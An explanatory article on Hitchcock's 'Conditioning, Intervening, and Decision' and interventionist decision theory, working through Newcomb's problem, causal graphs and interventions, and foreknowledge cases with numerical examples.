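# Hitchcock's "Conditioning, Intervening, and Decision" and interventionist decision theory

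## What is Newcomb's problem, and what is an intervention in a causal model?

Christopher Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015) is a philosophy paper about how to choose when an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Hitchcock builds on a proposal in Meek and Glymour's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that causal decision theory, one of the two main theories of rational choice, treats a choice as an intervention, meaning an outside cause that fixes what the agent does. He asks how the proposal fares in "exotic" situations, where a crystal ball or a time traveller has given the agent evidence about how the choice turns out. The journal *Synthese* published the paper online on 24 March 2015 and in print in 2016, in an issue on causation, probability and truth edited by Alexander Gebharter and Gerhard Schurz. Later writers usually cite it as 2016.

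The approach is now called interventionist decision theory. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, traces it from Meek and Glymour through the computer scientist Judea Pearl to Hitchcock and the philosopher Reuben Stern.

### Newcomb's problem

Most decision theorists agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent performs the act. They disagree about what "its probability if the agent performs the act" means. The disagreement makes no difference in most decisions, but it does in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

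Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the usual figures for Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that one, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both, and has then gone away. The agent knows all of this except what she predicted.

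| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it. The probability that matters is the ordinary conditional probability P(outcome | act), the one an onlooker would use after watching the agent choose. Let dollars measure utility, and suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then the totals are:

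One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box, and with these payoffs would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Its defenders compare the payoffs in each column of the table. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better either way, so it "dominates" one-boxing. Since the agent cannot change whether the box is full, CDT's defenders conclude that the agent should take both.

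Dominance reasoning like this can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, and concludes that he should not study. His argument fails because studying raises his chance of passing. Evidential and causal decision theorists agree on this, but they disagree about what kind of connection between act and state undermines a dominance argument. Evidential decision theorists think a correlation is enough, while causal decision theorists think the act must influence the state. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is already in the past, so nobody can influence it.

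One-boxers also point out that they tend to leave with more money. Causalists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who collects the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Neither side has persuaded the other. Nozick found that almost everyone thinks the answer is obvious, but that people split almost evenly on what it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favored taking two boxes and 31.2% favored taking one.

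Causal decision theorists have formulated their view in several ways. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper weighted outcomes by the probability of a conditional, such as "if I were to take one box, there would be a million in it". Some conditionals of this kind may have no definite truth value, such as "if someone had tossed this coin, it would have landed heads". David Lewis's version does without them by averaging over causal hypotheses, each a full account of how the outcomes depend on the acts, weighted by the agent's credence in it. Hitchcock's version replaces the conditionals with operations on a graph.

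### Causal graphs, the Markov condition and colliders

A causal model is a directed graph of causes and effects, together with probabilities that fit the graph. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause, or "parent", of Y. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes, since adding another may reveal a step in between. Following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

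Newcomb's problem can be modeled with four variables. D is the agent's disposition to one-box or to two-box, A is the act, F is 1 if the predictor expected one-boxing and so filled the opaque box and 0 if she did not, and V is the payoff. Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, takes the obvious causal story to be that the disposition is a common cause of the choice and the prediction, so arrows run from D to A and from D to F. The choice and the prediction together fix the payoff, so arrows also run from A to V and from F to V. There is no arrow between A and F in either direction, because the choice does not affect the prediction and the agent cannot see the prediction before choosing.

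The causal Markov condition connects such a graph to probabilities. It is the assumption that a variable, given its direct causes, is probabilistically independent of everything that is not its effect. In an example from Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021), sunscreen sales and ice cream sales are correlated, but the correlation disappears once we hold the weather fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition plays the same role as the weather, so someone who already knew the disposition would learn nothing more about the box from watching the agent choose.

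The condition has a consequence that does most of the work in what follows. The probability of any full assignment of values breaks up into one factor per variable, and each factor is the probability of that variable given its parents:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

For Newcomb's problem this comes to:

P(D, A, F, V) = P(D) × P(A | D) × P(F | D) × P(V | A, F)

The Markov condition is an assumption about the world and the choice of variables, and it can fail. Hitchcock's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Models* (2018), lists some of the ways, including measurements on entangled particles and badly chosen variables. If a common cause comes in many degrees but its variable has only the values "high" and "low", its effects can stay correlated even after we know which value it took. The disposition in the Newcomb graph therefore has to be fairly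 detailed, because a label such as "one-boxer" may leave out some of what the predictor noticed.

Variables can be correlated without influencing each other because of a common cause or a collider. A collider is a common effect of two variables, where two arrows on a path meet head to head, and learning its value can make otherwise independent causes correlated. In Stern's example, Fiona eats lunch at one restaurant and dinner at another, each with its own food supplier, so whether lunch was contaminated has no bearing on whether dinner was. The next day she has food poisoning. When she calls the lunch restaurant and learns that its food was fine, she rightly becomes more suspicious of dinner.

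Suppose, for example, that each meal has a 10% chance of being bad, that a bad meal always causes illness, and that nothing else does. Before Fiona falls ill, the probability that dinner was bad is 10%, whatever she knows about lunch. Once she is ill, it rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If she then learns that lunch was fine, it rises to 100%. Lunch had no effect on dinner, and the correlation between them comes entirely from what Fiona has learned about their common effect, her illness.

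The payoff V in Newcomb's problem is also a collider, because the choice and the prediction both have arrows into it. An agent who has not yet seen the payoff can ignore this, but it matters when the agent has foreknowledge, which is evidence about future events that is caused by those events.

### Interventions

Conditioning on A=a means treating the fact that A has the value a as evidence. It is evidence about whatever usually causes A, and therefore about the other effects of those causes. Vassend contrasts this with the probability of an outcome on the condition that someone *makes* the act happen.

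An intervention is an outside cause that fixes a variable's value and cuts its dependence on its usual causes. Pearl writes this as do(A=a). A randomized drug trial is an example. Education and health insurance normally affect who takes a drug for high blood pressure, so the people who take it differ from those who don't in many other ways. In the trial, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and insurance no longer affect it. In the causal graph, the intervention removes every arrow into the variable and leaves all other arrows in place.

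If an intervention sets Xₖ to xₖ, the new probability of an assignment with Xₖ = xₖ is the old product without the factor P(Xₖ | parents of Xₖ). Any assignment in which Xₖ has another value gets probability zero. The remaining factors stay the same, which amounts to assuming that the intervention disturbs only one mechanism.

For Newcomb's problem, the deleted factor is P(A | D):

P(D, F, V | do(A=a)) = P(D) × P(F | D) × P(V | A=a, F)

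To find the chance that the opaque box is full, add up over the possible dispositions. The two ways of supposing an act then give:

P(F=1 | do(A=a)) = sum over D of P(D) × P(F=1 | D)

P(F=1 | A=a) = sum over D of P(D | A=a) × P(F=1 | D)

The two lines differ in a single term. Under conditioning, the act is evidence about the disposition, so the weights are P(D | A=a), and they change with the act. Under an intervention the weights are the agent's prior probabilities for the dispositions, and the act does not appear on the right-hand side at all. The chance of a full box is then some number p, the same for both acts. The expected payoffs are:

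One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing gains exactly $1,000, whatever p is. If the agent thinks the two dispositions equally likely, p is 0.5 and the totals are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If the agent is 90% confident of having the one-boxing disposition, p is 0.892 and the totals are $892,000 and $893,000. This calculation reaches the same conclusion as the dominance argument, but it relies on the missing arrow between A and F, where the earlier argument relied on the claim that "you can't change the past".

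Stern prefers a second way to represent an intervention, which keeps the original arrows and adds a variable for the intervention, with an arrow into the act. The act is then a collider, because the disposition and the intervention both have arrows into it. As long as the agent does not already know what the act will be, the Markov condition implies that the intervention is independent of the disposition, and hence of the prediction. Conditioning on the intervention then gives the same answer as the do-operator.

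The interventions described so far are "hard" interventions, which completely override a variable's usual causes. A soft intervention only adds an influence. In an example from the *Causal Models* entry, researchers make regular cash payments to some parolees to see whether a higher income reduces reoffending. The payments raise income, but savings, job training and family help still affect it. Anyone who treats choices as hard interventions therefore makes the substantive assumption that the agent's usual dispositions do not influence the act.

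### The smoking gene

Many people who resist two-boxing accept the same reasoning when the common cause is medical. Suppose that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a gene promotes both. An agent would enjoy smoking but would hate to get cancer. Smoking is evidence that the agent has the gene, so a simple version of EDT recommends abstaining. Intervening to smoke does not change the probability of the gene, so a causal decision theorist smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use an arterial lesion in place of the gene, give the case Newcomb's own payoffs. Smoking is worth $1,000, and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under an intervention, smoking gains exactly $1,000, just as two-boxing does.

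Most readers side with CDT in this version. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses it as a teaching example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, and calls Newcomb's problem far more controversial. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject CDT and take one box, think the agent should smoke.

The smoking case is a disputed counterexample to EDT. The philosopher Ellery Eells answered it with what became known as the tickle defense. If the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, the agent can feel the urge before deciding. Once the agent knows about the urge, choosing to smoke gives no further evidence about the gene or cancer, so an evidential decision theorist can smoke as well.

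Hitchcock's encyclopedia entry describes a case where this reply does not work. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on any given day with probability 0.2. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas and give her migraines. Eating a banana and getting a migraine each have probability 0.9 when she has the deficiency and 0.1 when she doesn't. She grabs whatever food is at hand on her way to work and notices no craving, so she has no tickle to take into account. A banana is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and a migraine is worth -20.

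The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 conditional on her eating a banana and about 0.12 conditional on her not eating one. The evidential expected utilities are roughly −12 and −2.4, so under EDT she should not eat the banana. Under an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 whether or not she eats the banana. The expected utilities are then −4.2 with the banana and −5.2 without it, so she should eat it.

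## Do causal and evidential decision theorists disagree only about whether a choice is an intervention?

Evidential and causal decision theorists usually take themselves to disagree about what makes a choice rational. Meek and Glymour think that much of this debate is misplaced, because both camps can follow the same rule, which is to maximize conditional expected utility:

CEU(option) = sum over states y of P(y | option) × V(option, y)

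Here V is the value of taking the option in that state. On Meek and Glymour's account, the camps disagree about which event to substitute for "option". Evidential decision theorists condition on the act itself, such as taking one box, while causal decision theorists condition on an intervention to bring that act about. In Newcomb's problem, an intervention gives no evidence about what is in the opaque box, so conditioning on it makes the evidentialist's formula recommend taking both boxes.

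Meek and Glymour conclude that the difference between causal and evidential decision theorists "does not turn on any difference in normative principles" (quoted in Stern 2016, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*). They think the two camps disagree about a causal question, namely whether a person who decides is thereby intervening. They side with neither camp, and advise the agent to find out which kind of situation she is in and condition accordingly.

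It is sometimes easy to tell whether a choice is an intervention. In Stern's example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more likely to suffer from fatigue. But Moriah is going to use dye, and her iron levels don't influence whether she decides to use it. She is intervening, so she can ignore the statistics about fatigue. An evidential decision theorist can agree, since a decision to use dye is no evidence of iron deficiency.

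### Conditioning on an intervention and the do-operator

Meek and Glymour's proposal requires the intervention to be an event that has a probability. If I is that event, P(y | I) is an ordinary conditional probability, P(y and I) divided by P(I). Pearl's do-operator instead produces a new distribution, so P(y | do(A=a)) is not a ratio of two probabilities in the original distribution, although it is written like a conditional probability.

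The two methods give the same numbers in the cases considered so far, but the difference matters for the claim that both camps share a rule. An agent who uses the do-operator has arguably replaced the evidentialist's rule with a new one. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, thinks Meek and Glymour's own definition has this problem. They treat the ordinary probabilities as already conditional on nobody intervening, so every intervention has probability zero, and the ratio that would define probabilities conditional on an intervention is undefined. The agent is instead asking what would be likely given a hypothetical action, which is how causal decision theorists have always put the question.

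Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, brings the two methods back together. Take a causal model in which the background conditions u, the variables with no causes inside the model, determine everything else. Huber shows that the probability of an outcome after an intervention is an average of conditional probabilities, each of which holds the background fixed:

P(y | do(A=a)) = sum over u of P(y | A=a, u) × P(u)

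(Some of these conditional probabilities are undefined because the background may rule out the act. Huber notes that the model's equations can supply the missing values.) Holding fixed the act's direct causes is also enough. In Newcomb's problem the only direct cause is the disposition, and averaging over it gives the same chance of a full box for both acts, as before.

Huber concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a species of evidential decision theory. Someone who knows that an act has been *made* true has more evidence than someone who knows only that it is true, and an agent should use all her evidence. But the formula weights each background by P(u), whereas an evidentialist who conditions on the act would use P(u | A=a), and the whole dispute is about which weights to use. A companion note, Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, reaches the same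 probabilities by conditioning on the single proposition that the world obeys the model's equations, except that A=a replaces the equation for the act. But the weights remain P(u) only if the fact that an intervention has occurred is no evidence about the background. An evidentialist who doubts this can grant that intervening is a kind of conditioning and still take one box in Newcomb's problem.

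### Hitchcock's causal decision metatheory

Hitchcock takes a more modest thesis, which he calls "causal decision metatheory", from Meek and Glymour. As Stern reports it, the thesis is that anyone working on a decision problem should use a causal model to make explicit the causal structure they are assuming and the question they are asking.

People who agree about the causal structure can still ask different questions and each calculate the answer correctly. Suppose three people accept the same graph for Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's disposition fixes her act and the predictor reads the disposition with 99% accuracy. The first asks how much money to expect on learning that she has taken one box or two, and gets the evidentialist's figures of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. The second asks what she would get by intervening on the act, and finds that two boxes pay $1,000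 more. The third asks what she would get by intervening on the disposition before the prediction, and gets the same figures as the first.

The model does not determine which question a rational agent should ask. Hitchcock's metatheory is therefore compatible with both one-boxing and two-boxing, and it can still be right even if Meek and Glymour are wrong about what causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about.

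### Choices that are not interventions

Schwarz objects that the interventions Meek and Glymour need may not exist. Suppose that the agent's disposition fully determines her choice, and that the predictor sometimes errs because the predictor's evidence about the disposition is imperfect. Then the only outside influence is on the prediction, so nothing counts as an intervention on the act, yet the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have free will that escapes causation.

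Stern reaches a similar conclusion by asking why the predictor makes mistakes. If the predictor could not possibly be wrong, no outside cause can be acting on the choice, because such a cause would sometimes make the choice differ from the prediction. The same may be true of a predictor who is right 95% of the time. The errors may be pure chance, with no further cause that the agent could exploit, or they may occur only when the air pressure fluctuates. In both cases the agent should be certain that she is not intervening. Stern thinks she should then follow EDT, which values one box at $950,000 and two at $51,000. So the agent cannot tell from the predictor's accuracy alone whether she can intervene.

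One reply is that such an agent has no genuine choice. Pearl holds that agents should regard themselves as intervening whenever they make a genuine decision, and an interventionist can add that norms of rationality apply only to genuine decisions. Stern answers with Michael Dummett's argument that the agent must still decide. She does not know what she will do, but she knows that she will do whatever she decides. Thinking that the predictor already knows her choice does not help her make it.

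If Stern is right, these cases directly test Meek and Glymour's diagnosis. Their advice still works, because an agent who is certain that she is not intervening can condition on the act and take one box. But their account also implies that a causal decision theorist and an evidential decision theorist should agree once both accept that no intervention is available. They do not, because standard versions of CDT recommend two boxes even against a perfect predictor. A defender of those versions can accept every causal fact about the case and say that it is one of the unfortunate situations in which irrationality is rewarded, so the disagreement is about norms.

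Schwarz also describes a case in which an intervention exists but is the wrong kind of event. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are independent of her disposition, so they count as interventions in the technical sense. Conditioning on do(one box) then means conditioning on a muscle twitch. The agent does not control the twitch, and it need not respond to her beliefs or desires, so learning what tends to follow it does not tell her what to choose.

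Interventionists can exclude the twitch by adding Stern's requirement that an agent may regard herself as intervening only if the intention she forms by deliberating is among the outside causes of her act. This seems right, but it makes interventions even scarcer, since some outside causes no longer qualify.

### Uncertainty about the causal model

In his third objection, which he credits to Stern, Schwarz grants that the agent can intervene but supposes that she is unsure which causal model is true. In the smoking gene case, the variable I is 1 if the agent intervenes to smoke and 0 if she intervenes to abstain. She has credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses. On both, smoking does not cause cancer and I is independent of cancer, but the chances differ.

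| | Chance that I=1 | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Her overall credence that she will get cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she learns that I=1, this supports H1, which gave that event the higher chance. By Bayes' theorem her credence in H1 rises to (0.9 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.9. So:

P(cancer | I=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(cancer | I=0) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

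Suppose again that smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Conditional on the interventions, the expected utility of smoking is $181,000 and that of abstaining is $820,000. Under the rule, she should abstain, even though she is certain that smoking is harmless and that she is intervening.

Her credences are not at fault. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern imagines two meteorologists, one of whom is right. The pessimist gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each, and the optimist gives them 0.4 each. Both treat the events as independent. If you think the forecasters are equally likely to be right, your credence in bad air should be 0.6. When you see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the pessimist more and raise your credence in bad air to about 0.67. So even if the causal Markov condition holds for the chances in each hypothesis, it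 may not hold for the credences of someone who is unsure which hypothesis is true.

Hitchcock avoids this problem by considering only agents who put all their credence in a single causal model. He sets aside the case of several models, which he says in a note is considerably more complex. The objection therefore applies to that case and not to his own examples. But the restriction is severe, because people seldom know the exact strength of every causal connection that matters to them.

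Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, repairs the rule by borrowing the averaging over causal hypotheses that Lewis used, as did Brian Skyrms in a similar theory. Stern puts an intervention in the place of the act and weights its value under each hypothesis K by the agent's credence C(K):

U(a) = sum over K of C(K) × V(do(A=a), K)

Each K is a graph together with a set of chances that fits it. The weights C(K) are the agent's credences before she acts, so the act can no longer count as evidence for one hypothesis over another. In the example, the probability of cancer is 0.5 whether she smokes or abstains, so smoking is worth $501,000 and abstaining $500,000.

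Stern also wants to make Lewis's theory usable. The philosopher James Joyce objected that nobody can hold one of Lewis's hypotheses in mind, because each covers everything the agent cares about. Stern's hypotheses cover only the variables the agent is considering, which must include the common causes.

The repair creates a problem for Meek and Glymour, because the new formula is not conditional expected utility. An agent who must use it to reach the causalist answer is following a different norm from the evidentialist. Schwarz concludes that their diagnosis fails. Stern at first drew the same conclusion but now calls it "somewhat hasty". He proves that independence still holds after averaging if the intervention has the same chance under every hypothesis. If the chance of I=1 had been 0.5 under both H1 and H2, intervening would have been no evidence for either, and the probability of cancer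 would have stayed at 0.5.

He suggests two ways to guarantee this. A choice might be genuine only if the agent is certain of the chances of her options, or only if those chances are all equal. Stern does not insist on either, and he concedes that requiring equal chances may be naive. People often come to a decision with a strong inclination, and it is odd to say that a smoker who will probably light up is not really choosing.

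### Are interventions redundant?

Stern's formula ignores mere correlations in two ways, by averaging over causal hypotheses and by using the do-operator. Schwarz argues that the averaging is enough. By the time the agent chooses, the opaque box is either empty or full, so she can treat these as two causal hypotheses with the same graph and different chances. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more under each hypothesis, and so also on average, even if she conditions on the act rather than on an intervention. It therefore doesn't matter whether an intervention is available. Without the do-operator, Stern's formula becomes the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the hypotheses.

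Schwarz soon qualified this, reporting in *IDT again* that Stern had convinced him in conversation that "things are not so easy". One difficulty is that the argument works only if the hypotheses settle what is in the box. If the agent accepts a single hypothesis, the original Newcomb graph with a 99% accurate predictor, there is nothing to average over, and conditioning on the act favors taking one box. Only the do-operator then yields the causalist answer. Huber notes that Stern's theory, like those of Lewis and Skyrms, can give different recommendations depending on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

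The dispute depends partly on what the probabilities in a causal model are. Schwarz reads them as something like objective chances at the moment of decision, when the contents of the box are no longer a matter of chance. Stern denies that past events must have a probability of 0 or 1 in a causal model, because a variable whose value is certain cannot be correlated with anything, and a model of Newcomb's problem needs the prediction to be correlated with the choice. On Stern's reading, interventions are still needed.

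### Uncertainty about whether one is intervening

Meek and Glymour advise agents to find out whether they are intervening, but an agent may be unable to. Stern discusses this problem in the last chapter of his dissertation, which he published as a paper in 2019. He imagines 100 people facing Newcomb's problem, ten of whom have a kind of free will that breaks the link with their past behavior. None of the ten knows it. Each of the 100 should be 10% confident that she is intervening.

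The natural extension is to mix the two theories. Let c be the agent's credence that she is intervening, and p her prior credence that the box is full. With a 95% accurate predictor, the expected payoffs are:

One box: c × ($1,000,000 × p) + (1 − c) × $950,000

Two boxes: c × ($1,000,000 × p + $1,000) + (1 − c) × $51,000

Two-boxing gains her $1,000 over one-boxing if she is intervening, and one-boxing gains her $899,000 over two-boxing if she is not. Two-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff only if c, her credence that she is intervening, is greater than 899/900, or about 99.9%, whatever the value of p. If she is 50% confident that she is intervening, one-boxing has an expected advantage of $449,000. By this rule, a causal decision theorist who has even slight doubts that her choice is independent of her past should take one box.

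Stern rejects the mixture because an agent can fail to intervene in more than one way. Suppose that an obsession with Halloween makes children more likely both to have yellowish skin and to be ostracized at school, though the skin color does not cause the ostracism. Moriah does not know whether she has this obsession, which might be influencing her decision to use dye, so she is not certain that she is intervening. She is still certain that iron deficiency does not influence her decision. But the non-intervening part of the mixture conditions on having yellowish skin, however it came about, and that is evidence of iron deficiency. The rule therefore counts the risk of fatigue against the dye, which Moriah knows is a mistake.

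His alternative is to condition on the agent's *intention* to act, separately within each causal hypothesis:

U(a) = sum over K of P(K) × V(intending a, K)

The hypotheses can differ in what causes the intention. In some, nothing in the model causes it, so the intention is an intervention. In others, the obsession is one of its causes, so the intention is evidence about ostracism. Moriah gives no credence to a hypothesis in which iron deficiency causes the intention, so the calculation does not include fatigue.

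Stern's new rule also explains a common reaction to a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like them dead, provided that she is not one, but she believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Most philosophers think she should not press it. If pressing were an intervention, it would not be evidence that she is a psychopath, so she should press if her prior credence that she is one is low enough. Under Stern's rule, she should not press, because she is certain that she is not intervening.

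The same reasoning leads to an unpopular conclusion about the smoking gene. If the gene might be influencing the agent's intention, Stern thinks she has some reason to abstain, even though smoking does not cause cancer. He suggests that people overlook this because smoking is better than abstaining whether or not the agent has the gene, so they don't think to ask what her decision reveals. In Egan's case, pressing is good only if the agent is not a psychopath, so people are more likely to ask. A causal decision theorist can agree that the gene might influence the agent's intention and still say that she should smoke, because abstaining would not protect her.

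## How should you choose if a crystal ball has shown you part of the outcome?

The agents in the smoking and Newcomb cases have no evidence about how their choices will turn out. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow asks what such agents should do if an "oracle" tells them. An oracle, who might be a time traveler or own a crystal ball, gives the agent foreknowledge by reporting on the future as reliably as an ordinary witness reports on the past. Stern adds that the question matters even if nobody has such powers, because people who trust psychics still have to make decisions.

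### Why foreknowledge troubles causal decision theory

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, imagines an agent with a time machine who wants to save a document that apparently burned with the ancient Library of Alexandria. She can sneak the document out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. She is competent and well equipped, so she is confident that she would succeed in preventing the fire if she tried. CDT evaluates the plan using that confidence. But she also knows that the fire happened and that nobody can change the past, so any attempt to prevent it will fail. Egan thinks it is irrational to choose a plan that you know will fail when a better one is available. Similarly, if an infallible oracle says that a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes rather than poison the neighbors' dogs, which can't prevent the bite.

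Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, raises a related problem for David Lewis's version of CDT. An agent gets a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for a correct bet on tails. Based on the coin's chances, the expected value is $50 for heads and $25 for tails. But Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully reports that the coin lands tails on about 99% of the occasions when this agent bets. Based on the report, the expected value is $1 for heads and $49.50 for tails. Lewis held that such evidence overrides the chances, so by his standard the agent should bet on tails.

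Price then lets the agent decline to bet. Satan's report now concerns what happens if she bets, and on Lewis's theory agents should ignore probabilities conditional on their own acts. The only unconditional probabilities are the 50% chances, which favor betting on heads. It would be odd to switch from tails to heads because of an extra option that nobody wants. But if Lewis recommends tails in both versions, he gives up part of his CDT, and if he recommends heads in both, he gives up his view of evidence. Lewis had "no firm views" about foreknowledge, and thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

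Price's own solution is to redefine causation so that an outcome depends causally on an act whenever an expert adviser would count the act as evidence about the outcome, from the agent's point of view. CDT then recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box count as an effect of the choice, but few causal decision theorists would accept this redefinition.

Gallow thinks some of the trouble comes from a mistake about what would happen if the agent made a given choice. Suppose a bet costs $50 and returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle says it will land tails. A causalist who goes by the chances values the bet at $25 whatever the oracle says, and so recommends a bet that will lose. But betting has no influence on the coin, so Gallow holds the result of the toss fixed when he asks what would happen if the agent bet. The bet then loses $50, and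 CDT rejects it. This solution works because the oracle's news is about something the choice does not affect. News about an effect of the choice is harder to handle.

### Intervening before conditioning

Hitchcock's rule is to intervene first and condition on the foreknowledge afterwards. The agent works out the probabilities that would result from intervening to perform an act, and then updates those probabilities on what the oracle has told her. Orthodox causal decision theorists do this in the opposite order. Gallow writes the two rules as:

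Orthodox CDT: V(A) = (C₀ | E) · would_A · D

Hitchcock: H(A) = ((C₀ · would_A) | E) · D

Here C₀ is the agent's credences before she has any evidence, E is her evidence, and D lists the value of each possible world. The term would_A moves the probability of each world to the worlds that would result if she did A. So an orthodox causalist first asks what the evidence shows about the world, and then asks what the act would bring about in it. In a causal model, Hitchcock's rule comes to:

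H(a) = sum over worlds w of P_do(A=a)(w | E) × D(w)

The order matters only if the evidence concerns an effect of the act. Intervening changes only the probabilities of the act's effects, so updating on other evidence gives the same result before or after the intervention. Without foreknowledge, Hitchcock's rule therefore still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

When the evidence concerns an effect of the act, Stern explains that an agent who conditions before intervening treats it as information about what would happen by default, while one who conditions afterward treats it as information about what will happen given her choice. Suppose that a driver learns that her car will end up in a ditch. If that is where the car would go with nobody at the wheel, she has a reason to steer. If it is where the car will go given what she actually does, she should brace herself. A crystal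 ball shows the actual future, which includes the results of her choice, so an interventionist has a principled reason to condition after intervening.

Hitchcock applies this to Egan's library. In the version Stern describes, the agent can send a fleet of fire trucks back in time or go back herself and steal one book. In Hitchcock's model, no books survive, one does, or all do. He uses three yes-or-no variables, T, F and C, whose eight combinations are equally likely. His numbers fit the story if T=1 means the agent sends the trucks, T=0 means she attempts the theft, F=1 means something would defeat the trucks, and C=1 means conditions are right for the theft.

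The agent knows from history that not every book survived. This rules out the two combinations in which she sends the trucks and nothing defeats them (T=1 and F=0), leaving six. Of those six, two have F=0 and three have C=1.

| | Condition, then intervene | Intervene, then condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trucks save every book | 1/3 | 0 |
| Chance that the theft saves one volume | 1/2 | 1/2 |

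If saving the whole library is worth 100 times as much as saving one volume, conditioning first makes the trucks worth about 33 and the theft worth 0.5, which would mean the agent should send the trucks. But the trucks' one-third chance of success comes entirely from possibilities in which she doesn't send them, because she attempts the theft in both of the remaining combinations where nothing would defeat the trucks. If she first supposes that she sends the trucks, and then takes into account that not every book survived, she can infer that something defeats them. The trucks are then worth nothing, so she should steal the volume. Hitchcock's rule gives the answer that Egan thought no causal decision theory could give.

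The scenario may not make sense. Michael Dummett argued that an agent can affect the past only if she has no reliable independent information about those effects. Clark Glymour had a similar worry, which Hitchcock reports in a note. Perhaps the agent should conclude that if she prevents the fire, she will also cause the books to end up hidden somewhere, so that historians wrongly presume they burned. She might even bring them back to the present with her. The historical record would then give her no reason to expect the trucks to fail. Hitchcock sets these doubts aside to make the assumption most favorable to Egan's argument.

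### Blackened lungs and a fallen door

Stern tests Hitchcock's rule on an agent who would enjoy smoking but hate to get lung cancer. In this case smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. An oracle reveals that a future medical test will show that the agent's lungs have blackened. Versions of CDT differ on what she should do. On Jordan Howard Sobel's version, she has a reason to abstain, because smoking would raise her chance of cancer. Lewis's version supports smoking, roughly because the state of her lungs is already settled.

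Under Hitchcock's rule, she should smoke. Suppose half of all people with blackened lungs get cancer. Her chance of cancer given blackened lungs is then 50% whether she intervenes to smoke or to abstain, so smoking is the better choice because she enjoys it. Stern thinks this is the right answer.

But he also describes a case, due to Nevin Climenhaga, where the rule gives the wrong answer by causalist standards. A burglar will roll a 1,000-sided die to choose one of the 1,000 houses in a neighborhood. He will break down its door, if it is still standing, and steal what he can. The agent's infallible crystal ball shows her that tomorrow morning her front door will be lying on the ground. She could kick it down herself now, but that would hurt her foot.

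Suppose that a kick would certainly bring the door down, and that otherwise only the burglar could do it. If she intervenes to kick, she learns nothing about the burglar from the fallen door, and her chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000. If she intervenes not to kick, the burglar is certain to come, because only he could bring the door down. If a burglary would cost her $10,000 and a sore foot is as bad as losing $50, her expected loss is $60 if she kicks and $10,000 if she doesn't. Under Hitchcock's rule, she should therefore kick down her own door to make a burglary less likely, even though the kick has no influence on the die.

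The fallen door is a collider because the kick and the burglar can each cause it. Knowing about it therefore links them, just as Fiona's illness linked lunch and dinner. An orthodox causalist avoids this problem by updating on the fallen door first, and then holding the probability of a burglary fixed when comparing kicking with not kicking.

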